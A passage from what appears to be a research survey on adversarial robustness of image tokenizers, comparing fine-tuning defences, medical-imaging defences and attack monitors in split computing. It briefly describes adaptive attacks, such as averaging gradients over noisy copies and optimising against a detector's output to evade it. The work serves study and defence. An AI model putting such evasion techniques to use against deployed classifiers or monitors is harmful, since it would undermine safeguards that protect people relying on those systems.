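| 12/255 | 72.8% | 51.5% | 68.1% | 40.0% | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| 16/255 | 66.7% | 49.3% | 63.5% | 40.6% | 54.6% | 38.6% |

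Training at 8/255 gives most of the benefit. Training at 12/255 instead lowers UniTok's clean accuracy by a further five points and raises its accuracy under attack by only 1.4 points. The loss in clean accuracy also depends on how hard the task is. Training at 8/255 lowered UniTok's clean accuracy by nine points on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet but by only 1.4 points on the ten classes of Imagenette.

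The gains on question answering and retrieval are good evidence of transfer, because the training used neither text nor any of those datasets. In three published examples, the fine-tuned tokenizer also stopped the targeted encoding attack from changing the subject of a caption.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues trained a whole TiTok classifier, including the encoder and codebook, on attacked Imagenette images. When they put its tokenizer into FuseLIP, clean accuracy on the two retrieval tests was 15.2% and 31.8%, compared with at least 58% on both after encoder-only training at 8/255. They attribute the low accuracy to overfitting, but the training also had no term to keep the encodings close to those FuseLIP was trained on.

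They also suggest that CC3M, a collection almost three times the size of ImageNet, is better training data. They appear to base this on a comparison between a small tokenizer trained on ImageNet and a larger one trained on CC3M. When the larger tokenizer was trained at 8/255, ImageNet gave slightly better results than CC3M, with an average clean accuracy of 72.2% versus 70.3%, and 55.2% versus 54.5% under attack at 2/255.

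Training only the encoder took 1.17 seconds per image on the smaller FuseLIP system, compared with 2.56 seconds for the whole system. The time saved should be much greater for a system with a large language model.

### Six defences for medical tokenizers

Loughzali and colleagues tested six defences on the four tokenizers from their medical study:

- Pixel noise adds random noise to the image before encoding.
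- Quantisation smoothing adds noise to the encoding several times and takes a majority vote over the resulting codes.
- Encoder training teaches the encoder to give clean and attacked images the same codes.
- Decoder training teaches the decoder to produce realistic pictures even from attacked codes.
- The other two defences combine encoder training with smoothing or with decoder training.

The table gives AUCs under the encoding attack at 8/255, averaged over the three collections. It omits encoder training with smoothing, which changed the direct AUC by less than 0.013 compared with encoder training alone.

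| Defence | MedITok, decoded | MedITok, direct | UniTok, decoded | UniTok, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.947 | 0.913 | 0.937 | 0.903 |
| None | 0.697 | 0.104 | 0.856 | 0.409 |
| Pixel noise | 0.889 | 0.828 | 0.902 | 0.835 |
| Quantisation smoothing | 0.719 | 0.105 | 0.843 | 0.410 |
| Encoder training | 0.720 | 0.125 | 0.847 | 0.653 |
| Decoder training | 0.869 | 0.104 | 0.890 | 0.409 |
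| Encoder and decoder training | 0.870 | 0.125 | 0.900 | 0.653 |

Pixel noise looks like the best defence for these two tokenizers, but it made almost no difference to VQ-16 and FSQ. The MedITok result is also the least tested, because Loughzali and colleagues say they ran adapted attacks on every defence but report none for pixel noise. An attacker who knows about the noise can average the gradient over many noisy copies of the image to look for a change that still works across them. Until someone tries this, the 0.828 figure applies only to attackers who do not know about the defence.

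Decoder training can repair only the decoded use, because the direct head never receives the decoder's output.

Quantisation smoothing provides a certificate, but the end-to-end attack still reduced the AUC of the decoded use to zero on all four tokenizers. The method adds noise to the encoding, so the certificate covers only changes to the encoding. A guarantee about images would need a conversion like the one in REaaS. The certificate also guarantees only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. On two collections, FSQ's answers were certified at least 98% of the time, yet its accuracy was exactly 50%, the same as guessing.

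The adapted attacks on the trained encoders and decoders used a straight-through gradient and targeted the diagnosis made from the decoded image. They reduced the AUC to about zero for every tokenizer except FSQ, whose AUC ranged from 0.014 to 0.781 on two of the collections. A Carlini–Wagner attack on the trained encoders had nearly the same effect, leaving FSQ with an AUC of about 0.25.

Loughzali and colleagues conclude that the earlier gains came from misleading gradients. A simpler explanation is that the first test used an encoding attack and the second used an end-to-end attack. Encoder training adds no step that would block a gradient, and the end-to-end attack had already reduced the decoded use to about zero before any defence was added.

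### Comparing the two fine-tuning experiments

Fine-tuning the encoder worked for Bhagwatkar and colleagues and failed for Loughzali and colleagues, but the two teams did very different things.

| | Bhagwatkar and colleagues | Loughzali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | About 1.28 million | 128 from each collection |
| Passes over the images | One | Up to 40 |
| Attacked images | New ones at every step | Made once, in advance |
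| Objective | Return to the original encoding | Return to the same code, using the distance to the cell edge |
| End-to-end test | Mainly heads that read the encoding | Image classifiers that read the decoded picture |

With 128 images in batches of 32, 40 passes allow at most 160 updates to the encoder. The stored attacks also become outdated as the encoder changes, whereas Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked the current encoder each time. On MedITok, even before the attacker adapted, encoder training raised the direct AUC only from 0.104 to 0.125 against the kind of attack used in training.

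The end-to-end tests differ just as much. The medical image classifiers were fragile even without a tokenizer, so a stable encoder would not necessarily protect them when they run on decoded images. A tokenizer that reproduces the image faithfully may also reproduce some of the adversarial change. Loughzali and colleagues give no result for an adapted attack on the direct head, which would be closer to the tests on UniTok and FuseLIP.

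The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Loughzali and colleagues show that a small version of the training does not protect medical diagnosis, but they did not test the full method. The results on photographs do not show that the full method would work on medical images. Rathbun and colleagues found it important to train on images from the task itself instead of ImageNet, and CLIP's losses on satellite images also suggest this. A useful next test would be to fine-tune MedITok on a large medical collection, then run an end-to-end attack on its direct head.

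### Monitoring transmitted features

In split computing, the server can also check each encoding before using it. Esposito, Magliano and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Classification of Intentional vs. Unintentional Corruptions in the Split Computing context*, trained a small network to tell whether a corrupted encoding came from an attack or a hardware fault, since the two need different responses (security measures or repairs). Accuracy ranged from 75.9% to 93.9% across five bottleneck widths. The data came from only 50 images, and the network could not recognise an encoding as clean.

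A later version, which Esposito, Magliano and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Based Detection and Classification of Adversarial and Fault-Induced Threats in Split Computing*, adds the clean class and uses 2,500 images. With a three-channel bottleneck in a ResNet-50, the monitor scored 97.84% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, and increased the number of operations by 31%.

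Even with this score, a monitor can raise many false alarms. The three-channel monitor labelled 4.42% of clean encodings as attacks and detected 97.96% of attacks. If 100 of every 100,000 images were attacked, it would raise about 4,400 false alarms and detect 98 attacks. With nine channels, the false-alarm rate was 0.40%, but the monitor missed 4.02% of attacks.

The test attack changes the input to alter the norm of the encoding and stops when the server's answer changes. It is not designed to avoid the monitor, and Esposito and colleagues report no attack that is. An attacker with a copy of the monitor could add the monitor's output to the objective and search for an image that changes the server's answer while the monitor still classifies its encoding as clean.
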